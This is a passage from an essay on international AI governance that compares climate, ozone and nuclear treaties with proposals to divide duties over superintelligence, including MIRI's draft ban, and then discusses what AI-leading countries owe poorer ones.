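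The rich country that refused AI could afford to help, but Shue's principle determines only how much a party owes once some other argument has shown that it must contribute. The country might be obliged to help defend everyone against a stolen model, since it would also be defending itself. Supporting workers who lost their jobs to American chatbots seems more like America's responsibility.

Shue's reply about medicines also applies to the hospitals, because somebody normally pays for the service. On its own, benefit seems the weakest of the grounds, but it helps explain why Singapore might owe more than an equally rich country that uses AI less.

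### Climate: from two lists to self-set pledges

The principle is part of a binding treaty, the UN climate convention of 1992. Under Article 3(1), countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. An annex lists those countries.

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set emissions targets only for the countries on that list. Article 3 required them to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. Article 10 gave all parties general duties, such as keeping an inventory of emissions, but added no new commitments for countries not on the list.

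In July 1997, before negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol had finished, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set limits for developed countries without also setting them for developing ones in the same period. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. The countries that stayed met their targets, some by buying credits, and the collapse of Soviet-era industry after 1990 made the combined target much easier to meet. Worldwide emissions kept rising, and in about 2006 China, which had no target, became the largest emitter. South Korea and Singapore also had no targets, although they were richer than several countries that had them.

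Kyoto therefore went wrong partly because its two lists stayed the same while the world changed. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) suggested three criteria for setting countries' duties: responsibility for emissions, standard of living and opportunity to reduce emissions. Opportunity is separate from the other two because a country full of old coal plants may be able to make large cuts cheaply even if it is neither rich nor much to blame.

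The Paris Agreement of December 2015 dropped Kyoto's lists but kept the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, to which Article 2(2) adds "in the light of different national circumstances". Under Article 4(2) every country must prepare and maintain its own pledge, and under Article 4(3) each new pledge should go further than the last. Developed countries must still provide money under Article 9, but no article sets any country's emissions target.

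The Paris Agreement almost entirely avoided assigning blame for climate change. Before the conference, Shue (2015), in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, criticised governments that denied historical responsibility and argued that dismissing fairness relied on an outdated idea of national sovereignty. But in the decision accompanying the agreement, the conference stated that the article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

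Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each set its own pledge, but the pledges are too weak to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if countries carried out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under their current policies. The United States has also left the agreement twice. Countries that only partly keep their climate pledges still prevent some warming, but restraint over superintelligence might prevent nothing if it is only partly kept.

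### Ozone: a grace period and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 5 let a developing country delay each control by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. In 1990 governments amended Article 10 to create a fund that pays developing countries the agreed extra costs of complying. Article 4 restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty, which gave them another reason to join.

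Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries ended nearly all their use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010 to do the same. In 2009 the protocol and its parent convention became the first UN treaties that every country had ratified. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state around 2040.

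Few treaties have done better than the Montreal Protocol, but its makers had some luck. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they found substitutes fairly quickly. The grace period also had a drawback, because it let smugglers sell CFCs from countries that still made them into countries that had banned them.

Temporarily exempting some countries from CFC cuts was tolerable because each tonne of CFCs destroys only a little more ozone. If the exempt countries release a tenth of the world's total, a ten-year exemption delays a tenth of the cut.

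The threshold in Article 5 is also better designed than Kyoto's lists. To qualify for the delay, a country had to be a developing one and keep its use below a measurable level, so a heavy user could not qualify just by being poor.

### Nuclear weapons: two permanent classes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides countries by whether they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, which makes them nuclear-weapon states under Article IX. Article II forbids all other members to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges them to accept inspections. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

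None of the three grounds supports this division. The five had caused the danger, yet they kept their weapons while everyone else promised not to acquire any. The other countries accepted this partly because they didn't want their neighbours to have the bomb, and partly because the treaty offered them two things in return.

Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Members still disagree about what this right covers. Iran has long argued, and the United States has denied, that it includes enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for a reactor or for a bomb. In 2008 the main exporting countries opened civilian nuclear trade to India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Members that had given up weapons to obtain such trade could reasonably question what they had gained by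 doing so.

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can point out that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Their critics answer that, more than half a century after the treaty took effect, all five still have arsenals and are modernising them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must both hold such negotiations and conclude them. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

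Despite these broken or disputed promises, nuclear weapons have spread less than was once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. North Korea also joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. American security guarantees also persuaded some allies not to build weapons, so the limited spread is not due to the treaty alone.

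The cut-off date is the worst part to copy for AI. A rule that let existing builders of a dangerous system continue but barred newcomers would reward whoever had moved fastest. Companies that expected such a rule would hurry to finish before the date.

### Proposals to grade duties over AI

Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation, reports that two coalitions have proposed common but differentiated responsibilities for developed and developing countries in AI governance. Dividing duties only on that basis would repeat the Kyoto Protocol's mistake. China might get a developing country's lighter duties while training frontier models, and Portugal would get heavier duties without training any.

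The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, proposes a more flexible scheme in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. A country's obligations would depend on its development level, its technological capacity and its "governance foundation", roughly how well equipped it is to regulate. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have rights to supervise them. The paper cites the climate convention and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries as precedents.

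Their complaint about the present system is well founded. They cite a UN count showing that only seven of its 193 members had taken part in all seven main recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 had taken part in none. Developing countries can end up complying with rules they had almost no part in writing.

But the scheme has no tiers, thresholds or dates, so nobody can yet use it to work out a given country's duties. The measures can also conflict. China is a middle-income country with frontier companies and extensive AI regulations, so the income measure would lighten its duties and the others would add to them. At the World Trade Organization, members decide for themselves whether they count as developing. China said in September 2025 that it would stop seeking new special treatment there, but another country in its position might not do the same.

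Using the governance foundation as a measure could also discourage good government. Rwanda, unlike most low-income countries, has an AI strategy. Giving heavier duties to countries with better-equipped regulators would penalise Rwanda for its effort and give its neighbours a reason not to make one. The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by covering the extra costs of compliance.

The World Internet Conference's report also contains a tension. It warns of a "barrel effect", its name for the weakest-link problem, yet countries with weak regulators would get the lightest duties. The two ideas are compatible only if some duties have a minimum that applies everywhere.

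Human rights law may already supply part of that minimum. Druzin and colleagues argue that the duty to regulate AI varies with the activity and leaves each state some freedom to choose its means. The core of the duty is the same for every state, which must keep assessing the risks and have laws that can deter threats to life, including rules on who may set up and run a dangerous activity and how it must be supervised. A country with no frontier developers could meet this duty with a short law and a small office.

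Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, use the Kyoto Protocol as their precedent for tying duties to capabilities. They want a binding international agreement on AI and human rights, but they also want countries to accept variation in how each carries out common standards, because countries differ in electricity, digital skills and much else. They warn that laws written for highly digital societies can stifle innovation elsewhere.

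Their medical example suggests that different duties won't always be lighter. A European project has developed a system that estimates the carbohydrates in a meal from an image and calculates a diabetic's insulin dose. Its accuracy varies with local eating habits, including fasting during Ramadan. A country where people eat differently from the patients in the original data may therefore need extra tests, even if it is poor, and its own patients bear the risk if it skips them.

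A single category for developing countries would hide differences like these. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) groups countries in the Global South into several types by AI capability, with small island states in the Pacific and Caribbean as examples of one type. India and Tuvalu are both developing countries, but a duty to test frontier models would have a practical effect in India and almost none in Tuvalu.

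### No stock of emissions to divide

Kyoto's negotiators could compare countries' contributions to warming in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a tonne emitted in 1900 warms the planet much as a tonne emitted in 2000 does, and historians of energy can estimate each country's total. Caney used this to answer the objection that nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. We can still hold polluters responsible as a group and divide the costs according to how much each emitted.

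AI has no quantity that can be added up the way emissions can. The danger from superintelligence depends mostly on how capable the most advanced systems are and how well people control them, and a hundred old chatbots do not amount to a superintelligence. Some things do accumulate, such as chips, published research and open-weight models that nobody can recall, but they have no common unit and many of them also do good. A country's total use of compute would be a poor substitute because it doesn't distinguish a weather forecast from an attempt at superintelligence, or a careful developer from a careless one.

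Even ordinary investment figures can be wrong. The World Internet Conference's report gives private AI investment in 2024 as about $10.91 billion in the United States and $930 million in China, and both numbers are a tenth of those in the Stanford index it cites. The error doesn't change the ratio between the two countries, but any payment based on the totals would be wrong.

With AI, however, it is often possible to trace a harm to a particular model, as the Mexican government could after the theft of its taxpayer records. For harms like that, the simple version of the polluter-pays principle works better than it does for climate change. The principle doesn't help with extinction, so duties over superintelligence have to apply before any harm occurs and depend on what a country or company is able to do next.

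That ability can also change quickly. Kyoto took effect more than seven years after governments adopted it, whereas the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months. A treaty that named the countries building AI models today might miss some important ones by the time it took effect. Attaching the duty to an activity, such as training a model above a certain level, would be safer because any country that started the activity would take on the duty.

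Duties based on the opportunity to reduce a danger would apply to more than the builders of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that if several sizeable economies set the same requirements for any AI system entering their markets, developers everywhere would have a reason to meet them. Adopter countries could therefore reduce a danger they did little to create. The Netherlands could also do so through its control of chipmaking machines.

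### What a grace period could cover

Suppose a worldwide ban on building superintelligence gave latecomer countries ten years before it applied to them, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs, and five companies moved their data centres there to continue trying to build it. If each company had an independent 1% chance every year of building a superintelligence and losing control of it, the chance that at least one would do so within the ten years would be about 39%. The other countries would be at risk even if they all kept their promises. The exemption would also do little for the latecomers, who would be hosting foreign companies' dangerous projects.

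A grace period for reporting or testing is far less risky. Even well-off countries have barely started on either. Of the twenty middle powers in the mapping study, eleven have set up a body to evaluate AI models, but only the European Union's can act on what it finds. Most of the powers that address incident reporting have named somebody to receive the reports but haven't settled what must be reported or how soon. Only three provisions in all the documents state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. If Rwanda took five more years to set up reporting and testing, the danger from frontier models would hardly change, provided that the countries where developers train them tested them on time.

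The delay would be less useful without help. The Montreal Protocol's grace period came with funding, but similar support for AI, including a proposed UN fund, is still mostly at the planning stage. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests a global hub for skills, technology transfer and technical assistance, modelled on the UN's climate technology centre.

Any extra time should also end early if a country begins to host something dangerous, much as Article 5 denied the delay to heavy users of CFCs. This is harder to enforce for AI. A refrigerator factory is in one country, but a company registered in Kenya can rent chips in Norway and train a model there without moving any staff. Both countries would need to be bound by the duty from the first day. If it applied only where the company is registered, Kenya's grace period would cover the project, and if it applied only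 where the chips are, Norway would have to supervise a firm it knows little about.

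## What a ban on superintelligence would require of countries that do not build it

The most detailed proposal for a ban on superintelligence would give a country plenty to do even if nobody there trains large models or does other work that might create duties over superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

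Kenya is a good test case, because it has universities, data centres and many people who work on AI but no frontier developer.

### Kenya as a member

The central rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone may use up to 10²² operations without telling anybody. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs permission, and above 10²⁴ training is forbidden. Nobody may use more than 10²³ further operations to modify a model that already exists when the agreement takes effect.

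These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues want a margin of safety, citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year.

Suppose the University of Nairobi owned 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Training on them would reach the draft's lower limit in about a week and its upper limit in two years. A Swahili model that needed 5 × 10²² operations, a sixtieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, would take about five weeks to train. Before starting, the university would have to report its code and data and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to come to Nairobi and approve the project in writing, and either country's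 inspectors could refuse. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for safe uses such as medicine, but the university would have no right to one.

The ban would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory with 16 H100s would be exempt, but adding one more would bring the whole cluster under the rules. Kenya would have 120 days to find every cluster above this limit and register its location and serial numbers, and would have to update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips but need approval to move them, and a broken chip would count as working until somebody certified its destruction.

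Kenya would also have to stop certain research. The draft does not restrict research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease. It restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. Members may not fund, teach or publish anything on the banned list. Researchers in a country with few chips would most like to invent cheaper ways to train AI, so this rule could limit Kenyan computer scientists more than its neutral wording suggests.

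The suppliers would have heavier duties than Kenya. The executive council that governs the ban would have to approve every sale of chipmaking machines, even to another member. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so they would decide where the Dutch company ASML could sell its machines.

The council's members would have to agree on every decision, and each could veto the work of the technical body. They could also amend the agreement without anyone else's vote. Kenya could attend a review conference every three years and make suggestions, which the council could ignore. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit countries with great power or special leverage over AI, but none of the articles contains a procedure for admission. MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

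In return, Kenya could go on using existing AI, and the technical body would normally approve its purchases of chips from other members. Only council members would pay for the agreement's regular budget. But none of the articles entitles a member to chips, money or the use of anyone's models, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. In a post on the LessWrong forum, MIRI recommends giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters and having richer members help poorer ones with costs and expertise. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. A country with hardly any chips to replace would gain little from this unless somebody reserved new chips for it.

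### A second draft with more votes

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website has a companion treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same limits on training and chips but would divide power very differently.

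| | MIRI's draft agreement | Companion draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Votes for other members | None | One each in a conference that meets at least yearly |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it | Approval is automatic after 30 days unless the agency objects or asks for more time |
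| Inspecting a suspected site | All council members must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All members pay, on a scale based on the UN's |
| Amending the main text | Council members must agree | Every member must accept the change |

Under the companion treaty, the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones, even on where to set the training limit. The United States and China might never accept that. Scher and colleagues keep their council small so that it can respond quickly and reflect who has power over AI. But in a council of two that acts by consensus, each member can block an inspection of its own data centres. Kenya could object to particular inspectors, but it would have to let a team in within 24 hours of the council approving a visit.

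The companion treaty also has drawbacks for Kenya. It restricts more research, including any that makes frontier methods more efficient, even if only to use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Kenya would have to pay dues too, though probably small ones. The lowest rate on the UN's scale is 0.001%, which would be $1,000 a year if the agency's budget were $100 million.

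### Kenya as an outsider

If Kenya stayed out, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips. The draft defines these so broadly that the rule, read literally, covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Kenyans could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, under supervision, though Scher and colleagues mention ending this access if necessary. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement.

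Both drafts also allow force. If there is credible evidence that a country or company is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "protective actions" against it, whether or not the country has joined. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain what would end it. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured action of this kind.

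The definition of an attempt at superintelligence covers any unauthorised project that breaks the training limits, whatever its purpose. A thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, at a cost of roughly $560,000 if each rents for $2 an hour. An outsider could therefore fall under the definition by training a translation model with less computation than DeepSeek-V3 needed in 2024. Bombing such a project would hardly be proportionate, but the attacker would decide whether it was, and the council would review that decision only after the attack.

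### Duties without a signature

If Kenya joined, the agreement would bind it because it had consented. But that consent would count for less than usual, since two other countries could rewrite the terms and Kenya would lose access to most advanced chips if it refused.

If Kenya didn't join, the agreement couldn't impose any duties on it, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. The United States and China could still decline to sell Kenya chips, within the limits of their trade agreements, because Kenya has no general right to buy them. Bombing a Kenyan data centre would need a justification outside the agreement, because the members' promise not to treat such an attack as aggression couldn't waive the rights of a country that never joined.

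The Security Council could get round this problem. In 2004 it ordered all states, including those that had never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to adopt laws to keep these weapons away from terrorists. A similar order on superintelligence would bind Kenya because Kenya has accepted the UN Charter, but Britain, France or Russia could veto it.

Scher and colleagues rely instead on self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises this right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers who think states may act earlier usually require an attack to be imminent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes are better evidence that states will take such action than that it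 is legal.

The moral case for acting earlier than the law allows is that nobody could defend themselves once a superintelligence had taken control. That case is stronger the closer the project is to building one. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and none of them caused a catastrophe. Killing technicians to stop one more model like those would be very hard to defend. That judgment could change, because a model trained with the same amount of computation ten years from now might be much more dangerous, but the number of operations alone wouldn't be enough to decide.

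Self-defence might permit others to stop Kenya, but Kenya's own obligation to stop comes from the duty not to harm others, which applies without a treaty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in the Corfu Channel damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines, but it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

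By the same reasoning, Kenya shouldn't host a project that it knows could kill people everywhere. If it had large computing clusters, it would also have weak grounds for refusing inspection, much as someone who stores dynamite can't reasonably turn away the fire inspector. But this duty wouldn't require Kenya to pay dues or help monitor other countries.

### Owing something for other people's restraint

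The principle of *fair play* might support these further duties. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people limit their freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. John Rawls developed the idea, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he required that the arrangement be just and that people have willingly accepted its benefits or used it to further their interests. Under a ban, American and Chinese companies would give up enormous profits and Kenyans would be safer as a result, so Kenya might owe something in return.

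Nozick disagreed. He imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the area and assign every adult a day to run it. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the music and stories. Nozick thought you wouldn't have to give up your day when your turn came, because people can't put you in their debt by giving you something you never asked for.

Nobody can opt out of a lower risk of extinction, and villagers who have never heard of superintelligence did not ask for this benefit. The American philosopher George Klosko argues that everyone needs some benefits, such as national defence, whatever else they want. He thinks people owe a fair share of the burden of providing these even if they never requested them, provided that the benefit is worth the burden and the burden is fairly divided.

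Survival is about as clear an example as possible. Klosko's two conditions are harder to meet. A country that expected superintelligence to cure its people's diseases might reasonably deny that the ban was worth the sacrifice. It could also object that an agreement two countries can amend alone doesn't divide the burdens fairly.

The fair play argument is most persuasive when a country exploits the ban. Suppose an American company offered Kenya $1 billion to host a project that was illegal everywhere else. The offer would exist only because other countries had refused, so Kenya would profit from their restraint by taking the money. Unlike Nozick's listener, who merely opened a window, Kenya would be choosing to take the benefit, and Rawls's version of the principle applies only to those who make that choice.

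### Why apparent bystanders matter

This offer to Kenya is not far-fetched if such countries have something a developer wants. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argued that they have a lot to offer. At the time, research on catastrophic risk from AI concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. The paper argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil also deserve attention because they could host the computers that train dangerous models, supply the workers who label data, modify open-weight models and shape treaties. Some of these reasons have held up better than others.

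Many more countries could host a violation of the ban than could host a frontier developer. Abungu and colleagues cited an estimate that between 325 and 1,400 data centres worldwide had the ten megawatts then needed to host an AI supercomputer. In May 2025, American and Emirati companies announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, 500 times as much. But a ban would make small sites important again, because the thousand H100s that could break MIRI's limit in 12 days draw only about 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

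Abungu and colleagues also thought that countries like India were unlikely to lose access to the most powerful chips. That assumption now looks less certain. In January 2025 the American government published a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most of the world, including India. It dropped the rule in May, before the caps took effect.

The argument about data labelling has weakened most. Many companies train chatbots partly on human judgements about which answers are better, and workers in Kenya and other countries provide some of these judgements for low pay. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments raise these workers' minimum wage, require psychological support for them and tax the firms that hire them, partly to make dangerous AI more expensive to build. They admitted that leading companies might just pay the higher costs. They also foresaw that feedback from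 other AI models could reduce the need for human labellers. Developers have since relied more on such feedback, and on tasks in mathematics and programming that a computer can mark. Better wages would still help the workers but would probably do little to slow frontier AI.

The point about open-weight models is stronger than it was in 2023, since the best of them now trail the best closed models by about three months. MIRI's draft would limit the computation anyone could use to modify them, but 100 H100s could reach that limit in 12 days, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less. Abungu and colleagues wanted developers who modify the most advanced models to assess the risks, and to get official approval before release if the risks were severe or very uncertain. They conceded that this requires efficient and well-funded regulators, which most countries in the Global South have lacked.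 But they argued that India and Singapore can run such bodies when a goal matters enough, citing their tax authorities as evidence. This is a fair answer for those two countries, but not for one that struggles to collect taxes.

Abungu and colleagues were probably also right that developing countries can influence treaties. In 2001, after pressure from African and other developing countries, members of the World Trade Organization declared that governments could override drug patents to protect public health. In 2003 they also let countries that couldn't make their own medicines import cheap copies. In 2015 India helped keep differentiated responsibilities in the Paris Agreement. MIRI's draft would allow little influence of this kind, because the council can adopt amendments without other members.

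Abungu and colleagues warned that shutting these countries out would create suspicion and weaken support for any rules. They also worried that governments might come to see highly capable AI as essential to development and therefore favour looser rules. The South Centre's view that AI is above all a development issue is close to that position. A government that held such a view might be wrong about superintelligence, but it would be more likely to listen to people who had given it a vote.

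### What a state without chips or inspectors can do

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A country much poorer than Kenya, with no AI chips and no officials who would recognise one, could perform only some of the duties in the two drafts today.

| Duty | Can the country perform it alone? | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not building superintelligence | Yes | Nothing at present |
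| Refusing to host a project that it knows is illegal | Usually | Any investment it turns down |
| Admitting inspectors within 24 hours | Yes, where it controls the territory | Very little |
| Offering asylum to people who report violations | Yes | Little money, but perhaps a quarrel with a powerful country |
| Explaining suspicious activity within five days | Only if it has officials who understand the complaint | A few salaries |
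| Finding every cluster above 16 H100s | No | Inspectors and customs records that it doesn't have |
| Monitoring researchers and punishing violations | No | A new agency |

A country that joins a ban on superintelligence gives up nothing as long as it couldn't build it anyway. But if it hopes to have its own AI industry in 20 years, it would be giving up something that industry might be able to build.

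A small country might offer asylum to whistleblowers more readily than a country that builds AI. An engineer who exposed a secret American or Chinese project would be wise to leave both countries. Both drafts forbid members to retaliate against people who report violations, but a small state might doubt that this rule would protect it from the government whose project was exposed.

The duty to find every cluster is the least realistic. A country without AI chips could file an empty register, but it would have to search to know that the register was correct. Even rich countries would struggle. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their timetable allows two years to track down the smallest clusters, although the agreement requires every cluster to be on the register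 after 120 days. A fairer agreement would require a country only to search as well as it reasonably can.

Others could also do much of the searching more cheaply. Nvidia and its distributors have sales records, and a few officials at the technical body could check them for dozens of countries at once. The poor country would only need to share its import records and let somebody visit the addresses on the list. MIRI recognises that small countries may hesitate to join because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies, and it expects the United States and China to do most of the early work.

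A country that is unable to perform a duty is not to blame for failing, but it might still be attacked. Suppose a foreign company hid a thousand chips in a province that the government barely controlled. The government would not have broken the Corfu Channel rule, because it did not knowingly allow the chips to be there. Another state could still bomb the site under MIRI's draft, which permits action against companies as well as governments. Some states already claim a right to use force against armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them, though many others reject it. The government would therefore have good reason to invite inspectors in early, which would require little of it and give other states less excuse to attack.

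## What AI-leading countries owe to countries that are behind

A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres helps protect everyone, so it can reasonably ask what the countries that build AI will do in return. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, gave part of an answer at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency.

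Other people at the summit wanted money, computing power and better safety tests for poorer countries. These demands rest on four different duties, and someone could accept one and reject another.

| Duty | Ground | What it would mean for the bank | Justice or aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not to endanger others | People's right not to be harmed | The laboratory tests the agent before giving it internet access | Justice |
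| To compensate for harm | Whoever wrongfully causes a loss should repair it | The laboratory repays the stolen money | Justice |
| To help others protect themselves | The danger the builder created, or the other country's need | The builder country trains Barbadians to detect attacks | Justice if the builder created the danger, otherwise aid |
| To share benefits | Disputed | The bank gets good AI cheaply | Disputed |

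If Barbados has a claim of justice, it can demand what it is due, and the country that owes it can't decide to give less or to give to a more deserving country instead. Most philosophers think aid is a duty too, but the giver has more freedom over the amount and the recipient, and the duty usually ends once people have enough.

Hardly anyone denies the duty not to endanger others. Guterres appealed to it in July 2026 when he complained of an experiment on our societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A builder that breaches this duty owes compensation, but that doesn't cover losses from fair competition. Suppose American AI answers telephones so cheaply that a call centre in Bridgetown closes. Its staff may lose a lot, but a firm doesn't normally owe compensation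 to rivals it beats fairly. Many of the economic losses from transformative AI could be of this kind, so the workers would have to rely on aid or on a claim to share the benefits.

Helping others protect themselves can be a matter of justice or of aid, depending on whether the helper helped create the danger. A company that stores explosives beside a village owes the villagers a warning siren, while a neighbouring town that buys them one because they are poor is giving aid. Countries that build frontier models are in the company's position when those models help criminals attack Barbados, but not when a Barbadian ministry buys a simple program and uses it carelessly.

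### Whether sharing the gains is a matter of justice

In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that full justice, including limits on inequality, holds only within a state. A state forces its citizens to obey and claims to act in their name, so it has to justify to them why some have much less than others. No authority of that kind rules Americans and Barbadians together. Nagel still thought we must respect foreigners' basic rights and help people in desperate need. He could support sending an AI-discovered malaria drug to people who would die without it. But if Barbadians had decent lives and AI made Americans ten times richer, he would see no injustice in the gap.

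Cosmopolitans think that principles of justice apply to people everywhere. Thomas Pogge, one of the best known, argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries breach the duty not to harm by imposing international rules that foreseeably keep people in avoidable poverty. For example, anyone who seizes power in a poor country can sell its oil and borrow in its name, because foreign governments and banks treat them as its legitimate ruler. This argument doesn't assume that rich countries must limit global inequality, which Nagel denies. On Pogge's view, reforming the rules and paying poor people is closer to compensation than to charity.

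Pogge's argument applies to AI if AI-leading countries impose a rule and a feasible alternative would leave poor people better off. Patents on AI-discovered medicines are a good candidate, since a factory can often copy a drug for a fraction of its price. Limits on exporting advanced chips are a weaker candidate. They may slow development in countries that are behind, but if they also reduce the risk from superintelligence, removing them might leave people there worse off.

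The philosopher A. J. Julius objected that Nagel's view seems to let rulers escape the demands of justice by not claiming to act for the people they rule. If so, a country that used superintelligence to dominate Barbados, openly for its own benefit, might owe Barbadians less than their own government does, which seems backwards.

For now, the disagreement matters less for the poorest countries, because Nagel's minimum already covers people who die of treatable diseases, and helping them would cost far more than anyone is offering. The two views lead to different conclusions about middle-income countries such as Malaysia, where most people aren't desperate but could still fall far behind.

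### The right to share in scientific progress

There is also a legal argument for a duty to share. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Article 2(1) obliges each member to take steps towards the treaty's rights, to the maximum of its available resources, individually and "through international assistance and co-operation". In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) combine the two articles to argue that closing the gap in AI is a duty of cooperation rather than charity.

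They propose four tests for policies: who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a say in technical standards, and whether poorer countries build up their own capacity. Suppose an American company gave Kenyan clinics free use of a medical chatbot for a year. That would do well on benefits and perhaps on burdens, but Kenyans would have no say in how the chatbot is tested, and they might have nothing left when the year ended.

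The legal argument has serious gaps. China ratified the covenant in 2001, but the United States signed it in 1977 and has never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't bind the country with the most to share. It also doesn't specify how much help is owed or which country must help which. The UN committee that monitors the covenant has held since 1990 that international cooperation is an obligation. But when governments discussed a complaints procedure in January 2005, Britain, Canada and France accepted a moral duty to assist and denied that anyone was legally entitled to assistance.

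The covenant therefore gives a poor country a good argument against a member that refuses to cooperate at all, but it doesn't entitle that country to a specific amount of help. It also concerns the benefits of technology rather than possession of it, and a patient can benefit from a new drug without having the AI model that helped discover it.

### What the hosts asked for in Bridgetown

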